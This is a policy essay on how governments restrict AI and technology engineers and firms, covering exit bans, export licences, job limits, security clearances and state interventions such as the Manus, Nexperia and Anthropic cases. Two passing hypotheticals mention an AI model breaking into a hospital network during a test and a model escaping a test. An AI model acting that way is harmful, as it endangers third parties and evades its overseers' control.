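
*Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) cites the human rights group Safeguard Defenders, which counted about 136,000 court verdicts imposing exit bans in 2025, ten times as many as five years earlier. People often discovered their ban only when they tried to leave. These figures give some reason for concern, since they show that China's border system can enforce bans on a large scale. But they are a poor basis for estimating how many engineers the Commerce Ministry will stop, because they count court decisions, and many exit bans arise from legal disputes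 that have nothing to do with technology.

### The right to leave a country

Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, protects everyone's freedom to leave any country, including their own. A state may restrict that freedom only by law, and only where necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or other people's rights. The restriction must also be consistent with the other rights in the treaty.

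The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, explained in 1999 that under these conditions a restriction must be proportionate and the least intrusive measure that would work. In an example close to the case of an AI researcher, the committee said that a state cannot stop people from leaving merely because they know state secrets.

An exit ban under Article 4 of the Chinese regulation could meet these conditions if an engineer had illegally passed on a sensitive technology and was likely to do so again. The ban would be easier to defend if it had a time limit and came with written reasons. The permission system would probably not meet the conditions, because no published law sets it out and it restricts people for what they know. Restrictions on staff members' children are even harder to justify.

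China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it, so it is not bound by this test and is only obliged not to defeat the treaty's basic purpose. The United States ratified it in 1992 but declared that people could not rely on it directly in American courts.

Europeans have a stronger remedy. In *Bartik v. Russia* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia for refusing a passport to an engineer who had worked on secret rocket technology. The judges observed that someone who wanted to pass on secrets could do so without going abroad. That objection is stronger now, because an AI engineer can explain a training method on a video call.

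### American passport law

Other governments besides China's control the departure of people who hold sensitive technology, though Hamamoto concludes that China alone does so. Taiwan requires some engineers who work on state-funded core technologies to get approval before visiting mainland China. The Global Times article points out that Australia can cancel a passport on security grounds, and that the US State Department can refuse one if the applicant's activities abroad are likely to cause serious damage to national security or foreign policy. American citizens generally need a passport to leave the country, so refusing one can have much the same effect as an exit ban.

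The Supreme Court has limited this power. In the 1950s the State Department refused a passport to the artist Rockwell Kent, who would not sign a statement about whether he was a Communist. In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the Court ruled for him by five votes to four. It held that the liberty protected by the Fifth Amendment includes freedom to travel abroad, and that Congress had not clearly authorised officials to refuse passports because of a person's beliefs or associations.

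By then Congress had passed a law making it a crime for members of registered Communist organisations to apply for or use a passport. The Court struck down the law in *Aptheker v. Secretary of State* (1964) because it treated all members alike, regardless of how active they were, what they knew about the organisation's aims, where they were going or why.

The government won in *Haig v. Agee* (1981). Philip Agee, a former CIA officer, had announced a campaign to expose the agency's officers abroad, and the Secretary of State revoked his passport. By seven votes to two, the Court accepted that the government could restrict travel to prevent serious damage to national security. It emphasised that officials had acted because of Agee's conduct, not his beliefs. Agee was not entitled to a hearing before the revocation, because a statement of reasons and the chance of a prompt hearing afterwards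 were enough.

If the State Department required every researcher at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to get permission before going abroad, a judge applying *Kent* would first look for a law that authorised this, and the department would struggle to find one. Even if Congress passed such a law, it would have the fault the Court found in *Aptheker*, since it would treat a researcher going on holiday the same as one selling training code to a foreign army.

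The department would have a much stronger case against a single engineer if it had evidence of a plan to hand over dangerous technology. It would have more difficulty with an engineer who accepts a job in Beijing and promises to take nothing along. Agee had learned government secrets as a government employee and was already revealing them. The engineer would have learned a private company's methods, and the government would have to argue that the engineer's skill was itself a serious danger, which *Agee* supports only weakly.

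Passport law is also of little use against foreign staff, because their own governments issue their passports. The United States has a separate rule that lets border officers stop foreigners from leaving if they know national defence information and seem likely to disclose it. Officials used a similar power in 1950 to keep Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, in the country. He wanted to leave partly because the government had taken away his security clearance over alleged Communist ties. Officials let him go to China in 1955, and he went on to lead its missile programme.

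### What a travel limit can protect

The best argument for a travel limit is that AI engineers know things that published weights don't reveal. An engineer who has trained several large models knows which data mixtures worked, which ideas failed after weeks of expensive computing, and how to rescue a training run that is going wrong. A foreign competitor would learn much of this by hiring the engineer. A government that believes its security depends on keeping up in AI has an obvious reason to prevent such hires.

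A travel limit can stop an engineer from moving to California and working beside a new team for years, which is probably the best way to transfer experience. It does much less to stop a single valuable fact from getting out, because a disloyal employee can send it from home and a loyal one wouldn't reveal it at a conference anyway. It also protects less if the developer publishes its methods.

Timsina reports that Chinese officials also worried about AI executives becoming bargaining chips in the same way as Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese technology company Huawei. Canada arrested her in December 2018 at the request of the United States, and she did not return to China until September 2021. A few famous founders do face this danger, but a warning about particular countries would deal with most of it, and the danger does not explain why a little-known researcher should need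 permission to visit Thailand.

### Early departures and lost contacts

Because officials restrict people according to their importance, young researchers have an incentive to leave before they become important. Suppose ten students in China will become leading AI engineers, and three of them would normally move abroad in mid-career. A perfect permission system would keep those three. But if fear of being restricted led four of the ten to leave straight after university, China would keep six leading engineers instead of the seven it would have had without the system. Chinese researchers already working abroad have a similar reason to stay there, since returning for a good job could mean losing the freedom to leave again.

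Bloomberg warned in May that engineers with global ambitions might go abroad earlier and that companies might find it harder to recruit. Nobody has yet published figures showing that either has happened. The anecdotes are weak, and neither concerns AI engineers. One Beijing resident described colleagues discussing whether to get new passports before the September deadline. An employee of an immigration agency reported more enquiries about New Zealand, but that country had just made its visa for wealthy investors more attractive. There is also no public evidence of benefits, such as a case in which the permission system prevented a leak or stopped a foreign company from recruiting someone.

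The harm to collaboration is easier to see, though hard to measure. Liang stayed away from Paris and the American trip was cancelled when officials were still only giving advice. A formal permission system will probably prevent more such visits, partly because researchers who expect a long wait may not apply. If engineers in China and America cannot easily meet, they may also be slower to tell each other about safety problems, such as a model that escaped from a test or a safeguard that failed.

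The Australian Institute of International Affairs essay advises democracies not to copy China's controls, and to keep researchers through better funding, a sense of public purpose and carefully designed research security. Those measures cost money and will not keep everyone, but unlike China's controls, they do not give talented students a reason to leave early.

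## Limits on who may work on AI models, and for whom

An engineer can pass on sensitive knowledge without leaving the country, by working beside a foreign colleague or joining a foreign company's local office. American export law mostly restricts what foreign staff may see at work. Taiwan, South Korea and China also limit how their own people may use what they have learned, and in 2022 the United States imposed a similar limit on Americans who help Chinese chipmakers.

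### Six engineers in San Francisco

Suppose six engineers at an AI lab in San Francisco work on a model that broke into a hospital network during a test. BIS responds by adding the model's weights and training code to its control list. Exports to China, India and Iran now need a licence, but exports to Britain and Canada do not.

Under the deemed-export rule, the lab needs a licence to show a foreign engineer the code if it would need one to send the code to that engineer's country. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs* add that this can be the country where the engineer has permanent residency, if they gained it more recently than their citizenship, and that refugees and people granted asylum are exempt, like US permanent residents.

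| Engineer | Status | Country that counts | Licence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, born in Brazil | US citizen | None | No |
| Bo, a Chinese citizen | US permanent resident | None | No |
| Farid, an Iranian citizen | Has asylum in the US | None | No |
| Divya, an Indian citizen | Permanent resident of Britain, on a US work visa | Britain | No |
| Grace, born in China | Canadian citizen, on a US work visa | Canada | No |
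| Chen, a Chinese citizen | US work visa | China | Yes |

Five of the six can keep working as before. Bo and Chen are citizens of the same country and may have equally close ties to China, but Bo has a green card, so only Chen needs a licence.

The lab has to apply for Chen individually, because BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) allow only one person per application. It sends Chen's passport, visa and work permit, a letter describing what Chen will do with the code, and a CV that covers education, jobs, research and military service and explains any gaps. It also sends a technology control plan, which sets out how the lab will keep the code from other staff who would need a licence. BIS's policy is to approve an application unless it sees an unacceptable risk that the technology will reach the wrong people. Chen then promises in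 writing not to pass the code on without getting any permission the rules require, and the lab reports every year on Chen's job and visa.

The decision can take up to 90 days, and until it comes Chen must stay away from the controlled work. Chen would have to skip code reviews and many meetings, and might have to change teams.

The lab may still employ Chen, because the export regulations do not govern hiring. It could also hire someone who used to work for Zhipu, the Chinese developer on the US Entity List. But if that person were only on leave from Zhipu, the lab would need a licence to share with them any technology the regulations cover, because BIS would treat the transfer as one to Zhipu.

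Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out that an unreleased AI model can produce controlled information on demand. An employee working on something harmless might ask it a chemistry question and get an answer that needs a licence. Companies in other industries log who opens stored files, but Just Security recommends that AI labs log the questions staff ask internal models and the answers they get.

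If the answer concerns a weapon on the State Department's list, stricter rules apply. Boston College says they count every citizenship a person has ever held, so Grace would be treated as Chinese as well as Canadian. The State Department's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. According to Just Security, labs may have to exclude some staff from tests designed to draw out weapons information, a much smaller restriction than excluding them from the model.

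The control list actually has no entry for weights. The Biden administration's abandoned rule would have added one, but Chen would probably have been exempt. Perkins Coie explains that the rule exempted "permanent regular employees" of companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories. The June 2026 order against Anthropic at first had no such exemption. Officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models, but companies persuaded them to leave the idea out of the June executive order, according to a report in The Information cited by Just Security.

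### How many researchers are foreign

Roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated in July 2023, according to a count by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) cited by Just Security. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) finds a similar pattern in a sample of researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019. Of those working at American institutions, 31 percent had earned their first degree in the United States, 27 percent in China, and 11 percent each in India and Europe.

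Neither figure covers the staff of OpenAI or Anthropic, which do not publish comparable figures. CSET found that most of the leading researchers were late in their careers or retired, and about 74 percent had held university posts. The 70 percent also includes people like Ana and Bo, who need no licence. The share of lab staff who would need one must be well below 70 percent, though Chinese nationals would make up much of it. Existing exceptions let companies share some controlled technology with nationals of partner countries, but there is no comparable exception for China.

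### Americans in Chinese chip plants

In October 2022 BIS began requiring Americans to get a licence before helping advanced chip plants in China develop or make chips, even if all the machines and information involved were foreign. Until then, BIS had mostly used its power over Americans' activities against weapons programmes and foreign military intelligence.

In this rule, "US person" covers citizens, permanent residents, American companies and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States, according to the National Law Review. Chen therefore counts as a US person when advising a chip plant in Shanghai by video call from San Francisco, despite counting as a foreign person when looking at the lab's code.

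Within days, ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. The American toolmakers KLA and Lam Research withdrew engineers from YMTC, a Chinese memory-chip maker. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies. Executives whose work the rule covered had to get a licence, stop that work or give up their citizenship. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, had been an American citizen, but the company's annual report listed him as Chinese in 2025. It is unclear how much the rule influenced him.

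BIS later softened the rule. It explained that clerical work did not count as support, and in October 2023 it exempted individuals who work for companies based in the United States or closely allied countries. The exemption covered ASML's American engineers but not Americans employed by Chinese firms.

The rule made people stop work. Its effect on Chinese chipmaking is much harder to measure, because BIS cut off China's supply of advanced chipmaking machines at the same time. In 2023 Huawei launched a phone with a 7-nanometre chip made by the Chinese company SMIC, so the two measures together had not stopped China from making such chips.

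### Taiwan, South Korea and China

The Asian rules begin with a list of technologies or a category of secret and then restrict the people who have worked with it.

| Rule | Trigger | Duration | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule on American persons | Helping an advanced chip plant in China without a licence | No end date | Up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine |
| Taiwan's approval rule | Going to mainland China without approval after state-funded work on a core technology | During the work and normally three years after it | Fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million |
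| South Korea's industrial technology law | Leaking a national core technology abroad | No end date for secrecy, while job limits depend on the contract | At least three years in prison, plus a fine of up to 6.5 billion won |
| China's state secrets law | Leaving a post that involved state secrets | Usually one to five years, depending on the post | Discipline for breaking the job limits, prison for leaking secrets |

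Taiwan's rule restricts travel, but it also limits where engineers can work, since taking a job in mainland China usually requires going there. The rule applies only to government-funded work, so an engineer on a wholly private project can go without this approval. Taiwan relies on criminal law to protect private companies' secrets. In August 2025 prosecutors charged three people over the theft of secrets about 2-nanometre chips from TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, and asked for sentences of up to 14 years. One of them had left TSMC for Tokyo Electron, a Japanese supplier, so requiring approval for travel to mainland China would not have helped.

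The rules have not ended Chinese recruitment either. Between late 2020 and March 2025, Taiwanese investigators examined more than 100 suspected cases of illegal poaching. Some of the companies had disguised their Chinese ownership and opened offices in Taiwan, where engineers could work for them without going to China.

South Korean law mainly punishes the transfer of technology and does not ban changing employers. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for giving secrets about 18-nanometre memory chips to CXMT, a Chinese rival he had joined.

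Korean companies use contracts to restrict which jobs former employees can take. A designer of advanced memory chips left SK hynix in 2022 after signing a promise not to work for competitors for two years, and then joined the American company Micron. In early 2024, with about five months of the two years left, a court enforced the promise and set a penalty of 10 million won for each day of violation.

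Korean police recorded 27 cases of technology leaking abroad in 2024, up from nine in 2021. The increase could mean that the law deters few people or that the police have become better at detecting leaks, and the totals alone are not enough to tell which.

In China, people who leave a post that involved state secrets enter a declassification period. Until it ends, they may not take jobs or go abroad in breach of the secrecy rules, which generally keep them from working for foreign organisations. The period is usually three to five years for the most sensitive posts and one to two years for ordinary ones. The duty to keep the secrets continues afterwards. The rules cover an engineer at a private AI company only if the job involves state secrets, for example through a defence contract. Beijing publishes no figures on how many people the rules keep from foreign employers.

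### What could be extended to AI researchers

BIS could apply the deemed-export rule to AI staff without a new law, by putting weights and training methods on the control list or by sending one company a letter. Mayer Brown warns that, on a broad reading of the June letter, even foreign employees who maintain a lab's AI systems might need licences. The rule would have less effect at a company that publishes its models, since Chen can read public weights like anyone else.

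The rule on American persons already covers some AI work. In a May 2025 policy statement, BIS warned that Americans might need a licence to support the training of a model if they knew the model was meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in China or certain other countries. BIS could issue a broader regulation restricting all American help with frontier models in China, arguing, as it did for chips, that the technology also serves weapons programmes. That argument would be weaker for an American who joins Moonshot to improve a coding assistant. A ban on working for any foreign AI company, including France's Mistral, would almost certainly need an act of Congress.

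A national version of the SK hynix contract would too. California, where most of the leading labs are based, does not enforce promises not to work for a competitor. A federal law could override this, but an export regulation is poorly suited to doing so.

Governments in Asia have broader powers. Taiwan's cabinet can add AI methods to its list of core technologies, although it would need new legislation to extend the approval rule to private projects. South Korea's industry ministry can designate new core technologies, including those that belong to private companies, after a committee review. Chinese agencies can bring a lab's staff under the secrecy rules by classifying part of the lab's work.

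### Security clearances for lab staff

The US government may soon try stricter limits. In early December 2026, the NSA and American technology companies announced that at least one important cryptographic protocol was weaker than people had believed. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, describes proposals to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry. The proposals would also give the NSA the first look at significant code-breaking results.

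The same sources said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported a government role, saying officials were right to decide that they should determine who sees such work.

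A clearance would involve more checks than an export licence. Government investigators can examine an applicant's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct using intelligence that no employer has, and they can keep checking after the person is hired. They would also examine American citizens, whom the deemed-export rule does not cover, even though an American with gambling debts may be easier for a foreign spy to recruit than Chen is.

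But the government normally gives clearances only to citizens, so only Ana could apply. Bo and Farid, who need no export licence, would lose access along with Chen, Divya and Grace. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it. An American who is refused a clearance has limited recourse, because courts have generally declined to review the security judgement behind a refusal since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988).

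The legal basis is also doubtful. The government can require clearances for people who handle its secrets or work on its contracts, but it generally cannot classify a lab's privately funded research. A compulsory scheme for all frontier labs would therefore probably need a statute.

A voluntary scheme is easier to set up. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the White House told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies. These partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting". The labs have already begun to vet staff themselves. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence services to watch for threats among its own employees. Anthropic has also told investors that people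 apply for its jobs under false identities.

Government help could solve a problem with these private checks. When a California employer hires an outside firm to investigate someone, state law requires the employer to explain the inquiry, get written permission and offer the person a copy of the report, which would be useful to a spy. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation about access. This would protect sources, but an honest engineer would be unable to correct a mistake in the file.

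Just Security proposes matching the checks to the job. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. People who run hacking or weapons tests would also answer questions about their foreign contacts, and the few who can move the weights or disable safeguards would undergo something close to a clearance investigation. This seems better than requiring clearances for everyone, because most lab employees don't need access to the weights.

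### Objections and replies

Many researchers object that such rules will drive talent away, but the evidence on people already in the United States is fairly reassuring. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, despite visa delays and a series of prosecutions that often collapsed, 87 were still at American institutions and only ten had moved to Chinese ones.

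But even a few departures can matter a lot. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and later founded Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3. Fewer Chinese researchers may also be coming to the United States. American institutions' share of researchers in the NeurIPS sample fell from 59 percent in 2019 to 42 percent in 2022, while China's rose from 11 to 28 percent.

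The United States would struggle to replace these people. Jeremy Neufeld, an immigration researcher quoted in Axios' *Immigrant founders are the norm in key U.S. AI firms* (2025), points out that China has a much larger population and produces far more science and engineering graduates. ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy but Who's Powering AI* (2025) adds that each Chinese-born researcher the United States attracts is one fewer for China. If Chen gives up waiting for the lab and moves to Beijing, China will gain the experience that the rule was supposed to protect.

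Supporters reply that theft does happen. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) calls Silicon Valley's fears about Chinese nationals "not unfounded". In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets while involved with Chinese technology companies. Such theft is a good reason to monitor who copies files, but a much weaker one for barring thousands of people who have copied nothing.

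The harm from delay may be easier to see in cryptography. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The security expert Christopher Soghoian expects foreign companies to do the research anyway, and told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." A short pause could still be worthwhile if it gives banks and browser makers time to replace a weak protocol before someone publishes an attack, but an indefinite one keeps American researchers from looking for the next weakness.

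The rules also treat people differently because of their nationality. American law forbids most employers to reject citizens, refugees and many permanent residents because of their citizenship status, unless another law or a government contract requires it. General Motors paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle claims that its export checks had discriminated against some of these workers. A lab that refused to hire Farid as a precaution could be breaking the law. Chen has less protection, although the law also forbids employers to discriminate by national origin.

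Just Security proposes judging people by their conduct and contacts. Its model is an arms-export rule under which some employers screen staff for regular travel to certain countries, business ties there and continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals. This is fairer than a ban based on citizenship, but a Chinese engineer who phones their parents every week has continuing contact with Chinese nationals. Unless investigators distinguish relatives from officials and business partners, the test will catch much the same people as a ban. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese already felt racially profiled by the US government.

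Limits on working for rivals raise a different objection, because they can stop people from using the only skill they have. The UN's covenant on economic and social rights protects freely chosen work, though it allows limits set by law. Before enforcing a job restriction, Korean courts consider how long it lasts and whether the employer paid for it. When the best open model is only months behind the best closed one, much of what an engineer knows will be out of date within a year or two, so Taiwan's three years or China's five would be hard to justify for most AI staff. A government that wants an engineer to stay out of the industry for a year could pay the engineer's salary for that year, which would give it a reason to choose carefully whom it restricts.

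## How states have taken control of technology firms

Exit bans and security clearances restrict individual engineers, but an AI company's managers and owners decide whether to publish its weights. To influence that decision, a government has to pressure the company or take control of part of it. Since 2020, China, the United States and the Netherlands have done both to technology firms. None of these disputes was about publishing weights, but a state could try to use most of the same powers on an AI lab.

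### Undoing Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus makes an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports. Its founders started the company in China in 2022. In the summer of 2025 they moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore and closed the Chinese operation. Meta bought Manus that December for about $2 billion.

Chinese officials first considered the rules on exporting technology and sending data abroad. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) explains that regulators can use these rules to punish a transfer but not to reverse a change of ownership. Competition law does allow a reversal, but the regulator would have needed evidence of harm to competition and would have had to publish its reasons. The security rules on foreign investment, in force since 2021, require neither. They let the state planning agency review a deal that nobody reported to it, and attach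 conditions to the deal or forbid it. The agency's decision is final under Chinese law.

On 27 April 2026 the agency forbade Meta's purchase of Manus in a one-sentence statement that gave no explanation. The statement did not name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). It referred to the Manus "project" rather than to a particular company, which O'Melveny takes as a sign that Beijing was disregarding the registration in Singapore. China had never before used these rules to undo a completed deal.

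Meta obeyed China's order to undo its purchase of Manus, and by June it had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with the startup (Lee, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*, 2026). Manus's original investors planned to buy it back for $2 billion (Mullick, *Meta faces $2 billion buyback as China orders reversal*, 2026). In August Manus told users that it was becoming independent again and would delete some data created since the sale (ChinaTechNews, *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026).

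Beijing could enforce its order against Manus, a Singapore company, partly because two of the founders were in China. The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* reports that they had been unable to leave since March. Another reason is that Meta sells a lot of advertising to Chinese firms. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* quotes observers who saw the order as a warning to other startups and a bargaining chip before a summit between Xi and Trump. The order returned Manus to its former owners, but Meta had already built the startup's technology into its own products, and its engineers will remember how it worked.

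### Ant Group's listing and Didi's fine

Ant Group, which runs the Chinese payment app Alipay, planned to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020. It expected to raise at least $34 billion, more than any company before it, at a valuation of over $300 billion. On 24 October its founder, Jack Ma, gave a speech accusing Chinese banks of having a pawnshop mentality and regulators of holding back innovation. On 2 November four regulators summoned Ma and two executives. The same day, officials published draft rules that would require online lenders to provide at least 30 percent of the money for loans they made jointly with banks. Ant had been supplying about 2 percent of the credit on its platform. The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing on 3 November, citing the change in regulation.

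The draft rule dealt with a real problem, since Ant earned fees on loans while banks carried most of the losses. But regulators had known about this for years before they acted, ten days after the speech. Ant then spent more than two years reorganising under their supervision. Ma gave up control in January 2023, and that July regulators fined the company 7.12 billion yuan, about $985 million. A share buyback the same month valued Ant at about $79 billion, roughly a quarter of its 2020 valuation.

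The ride-hailing company Didi raised $4.4 billion when it listed in New York on 30 June 2021, although Chinese regulators had reportedly urged it to wait until it had checked its data security. On 2 July the Cyberspace Administration of China opened a cybersecurity review and stopped Didi from registering new users, and on 4 July it ordered app stores to remove the app. By the time Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022, its shares had lost more than 80 percent of their value.

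In July 2022 the regulator fined Didi 8.03 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, for illegally collecting personal data, including nearly 12 million screenshots from users' phones. It also accused the company of endangering national security but kept the details secret. Didi could register new users again from January 2023.

The campaign against large internet firms eased that year, and financial regulators announced in July that the platforms had corrected most of their problems. In February 2025 Xi invited Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a meeting of leading entrepreneurs.

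### A 1 percent stake with a board seat

China can also influence a company more quietly through a special management share, often called a golden share. This is a small stake, usually about 1 percent, that gives a state investor rights far beyond its size. The Communist Party endorsed the idea for media companies in 2013. In April 2021 a company backed by the internet regulator paid about 2 million yuan for 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and the right to appoint one of its three directors. State investors later took a similar stake in an Alibaba media business, and they already had one in a subsidiary of the social network Weibo.

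The other owners can outvote an ordinary shareholder with 1 percent, but a special share can give its holder a board seat and a veto over named decisions, such as what a news app publishes or who edits it. Companies rarely disclose the exact terms. Without a veto, one director out of three can be outvoted, so the state's influence depends on the other two knowing that the state appointed their colleague. ByteDance says the state's stake has no bearing on its business outside China.

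China can use golden shares to influence companies without an emergency or an order that they could challenge in court. The state's director learns of a company's plans early and can object before the company announces them. The US government also took a golden share in U.S. Steel in June 2025, as a condition of letting a Japanese company buy it, and can now veto some plant closures or a move of the headquarters.

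### TikTok and the algorithm ByteDance could not freely sell

In 2020 the first Trump administration tried to make ByteDance sell TikTok's American business. That August, China responded by adding recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted technology exports, so ByteDance needed Beijing's permission to include TikTok's algorithm, its most valuable technology, in a sale. American judges blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok, and the attempt to force a sale failed.

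In April 2024, Congress passed a law that gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok. App stores and hosting companies that kept TikTok available after that date would face fines of up to $5,000 per user, which could in theory total $850 billion for its roughly 170 million American users. Lawmakers said they feared Beijing would obtain Americans' data and secretly influence what Americans watched. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline, relying on the fear about data.

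TikTok went offline for about half a day and came back when Trump, who was about to return to office, promised not to enforce the law. He then repeatedly postponed enforcement. He had credited the app with helping him win young voters, which may explain the postponements better than any change in the security risk.

The sale closed in January 2026, about a year after the original deadline. A new joint venture runs the American app. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX of Abu Dhabi each own 15 percent, and ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the law's limit. The venture retrains the recommendation algorithm on American data but licenses the technology from ByteDance. The license allowed China to keep the algorithm under Chinese ownership. It is also hard to reconcile with the law, which forbids TikTok's new owners to cooperate with ByteDance on running the algorithm, although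 Trump had formally declared that the plan complied.

### The Dutch minister and Nexperia

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes simple chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. The Chinese company Wingtech bought all of it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan. The United States put Wingtech on its Entity List in December 2024. On 30 September 2025 it extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, which would include Nexperia, according to Baker McKenzie's *Dutch Government Uses Rare Emergency Powers to Intervene in Chinese-Owned Nexperia* (2025).

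The same day, the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, which no government had used since 1952. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), the minister acted because Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, appeared to be improperly moving money, technology and knowledge to a foreign company, and Europe might lose the ability to make the chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nexperia conflict spills overseas as it halts exports to China* adds that the United States had pressed the Dutch to reduce Chinese influence.

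The minister did not nationalise the company. For one year, Nexperia could not move parts of its business, dismiss executives or make major strategic decisions without the government's approval (Saha, 2025, *Dutch government lifts controls on Nexperia*). The minister could also reverse decisions already made. Wingtech could challenge the order in court, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

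Separately, some of Nexperia's directors went to the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that deals with badly run companies. In October it suspended Zhang and put all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator. The court's summary, *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, stresses that Wingtech's subsidiary still owns the shares but has temporarily lost its voting majority.

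China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Honda halved production at its plant in Ontario on 27 October and planned to close it for a week, according to Caixin Global's *China Netherlands Tussle Over Nexperia Threatens Global Auto Supply Chain* (2025). Two days later, European carmakers warned that they might have to stop production within days. The minister had acted to protect Europe's chip supply, but within a month it was in much greater danger. On 19 November he suspended the order after talks in which China agreed to let exports resume. Nexperia must still report any transfer of knowledge or production equipment between its sites.

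The court's measures remained in place, and in February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation. Nexperia's Chinese units now operate separately from the rest of the company. Nexperia is suing Wingtech, Zhang and its own former Chinese arm for an estimated $2 billion (Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026)). Wingtech has asked a court in Dongguan, in southern China, to award it 8 billion yuan and restore its control of Nexperia. That court has frozen 2.1 billion yuan of assets.

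On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims and let the court-appointed managers look for investors, with penalties of up to €300 million. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that Wingtech will appeal and considers the ruling void in China. Wingtech's revenue fell 93 percent in the first nine months of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026), presumably in part because it can no longer count Nexperia's sales as its own.

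### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

A government can also hurt a company by refusing to buy from it. Anthropic had supplied the Pentagon under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it didn't, he said, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on the 26th. The next day Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Formal letters designating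 Anthropic a supply-chain risk followed in early March. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) calls the designation the first applied to an American company.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's actions on 26 March and ruled them unlawful on 27 August. That case concerned section 3252 of the military code, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system. The section lets the Pentagon keep a supplier out of those systems, but it doesn't let the Pentagon forbid contractors to deal with that supplier elsewhere. The government's lawyers had conceded much of this before the August ruling, and *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* records their statement that contractors could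 use Claude for other work.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is most damaging to the government in its findings on motive. Officials wrote their four-page justification one business day after Hegseth had announced the result, and in it they complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the designation, the official who had written it emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The government first suggested that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation, but dropped the claim after Anthropic showed that it cannot reach or change a model once the Pentagon has it. Judge Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism.

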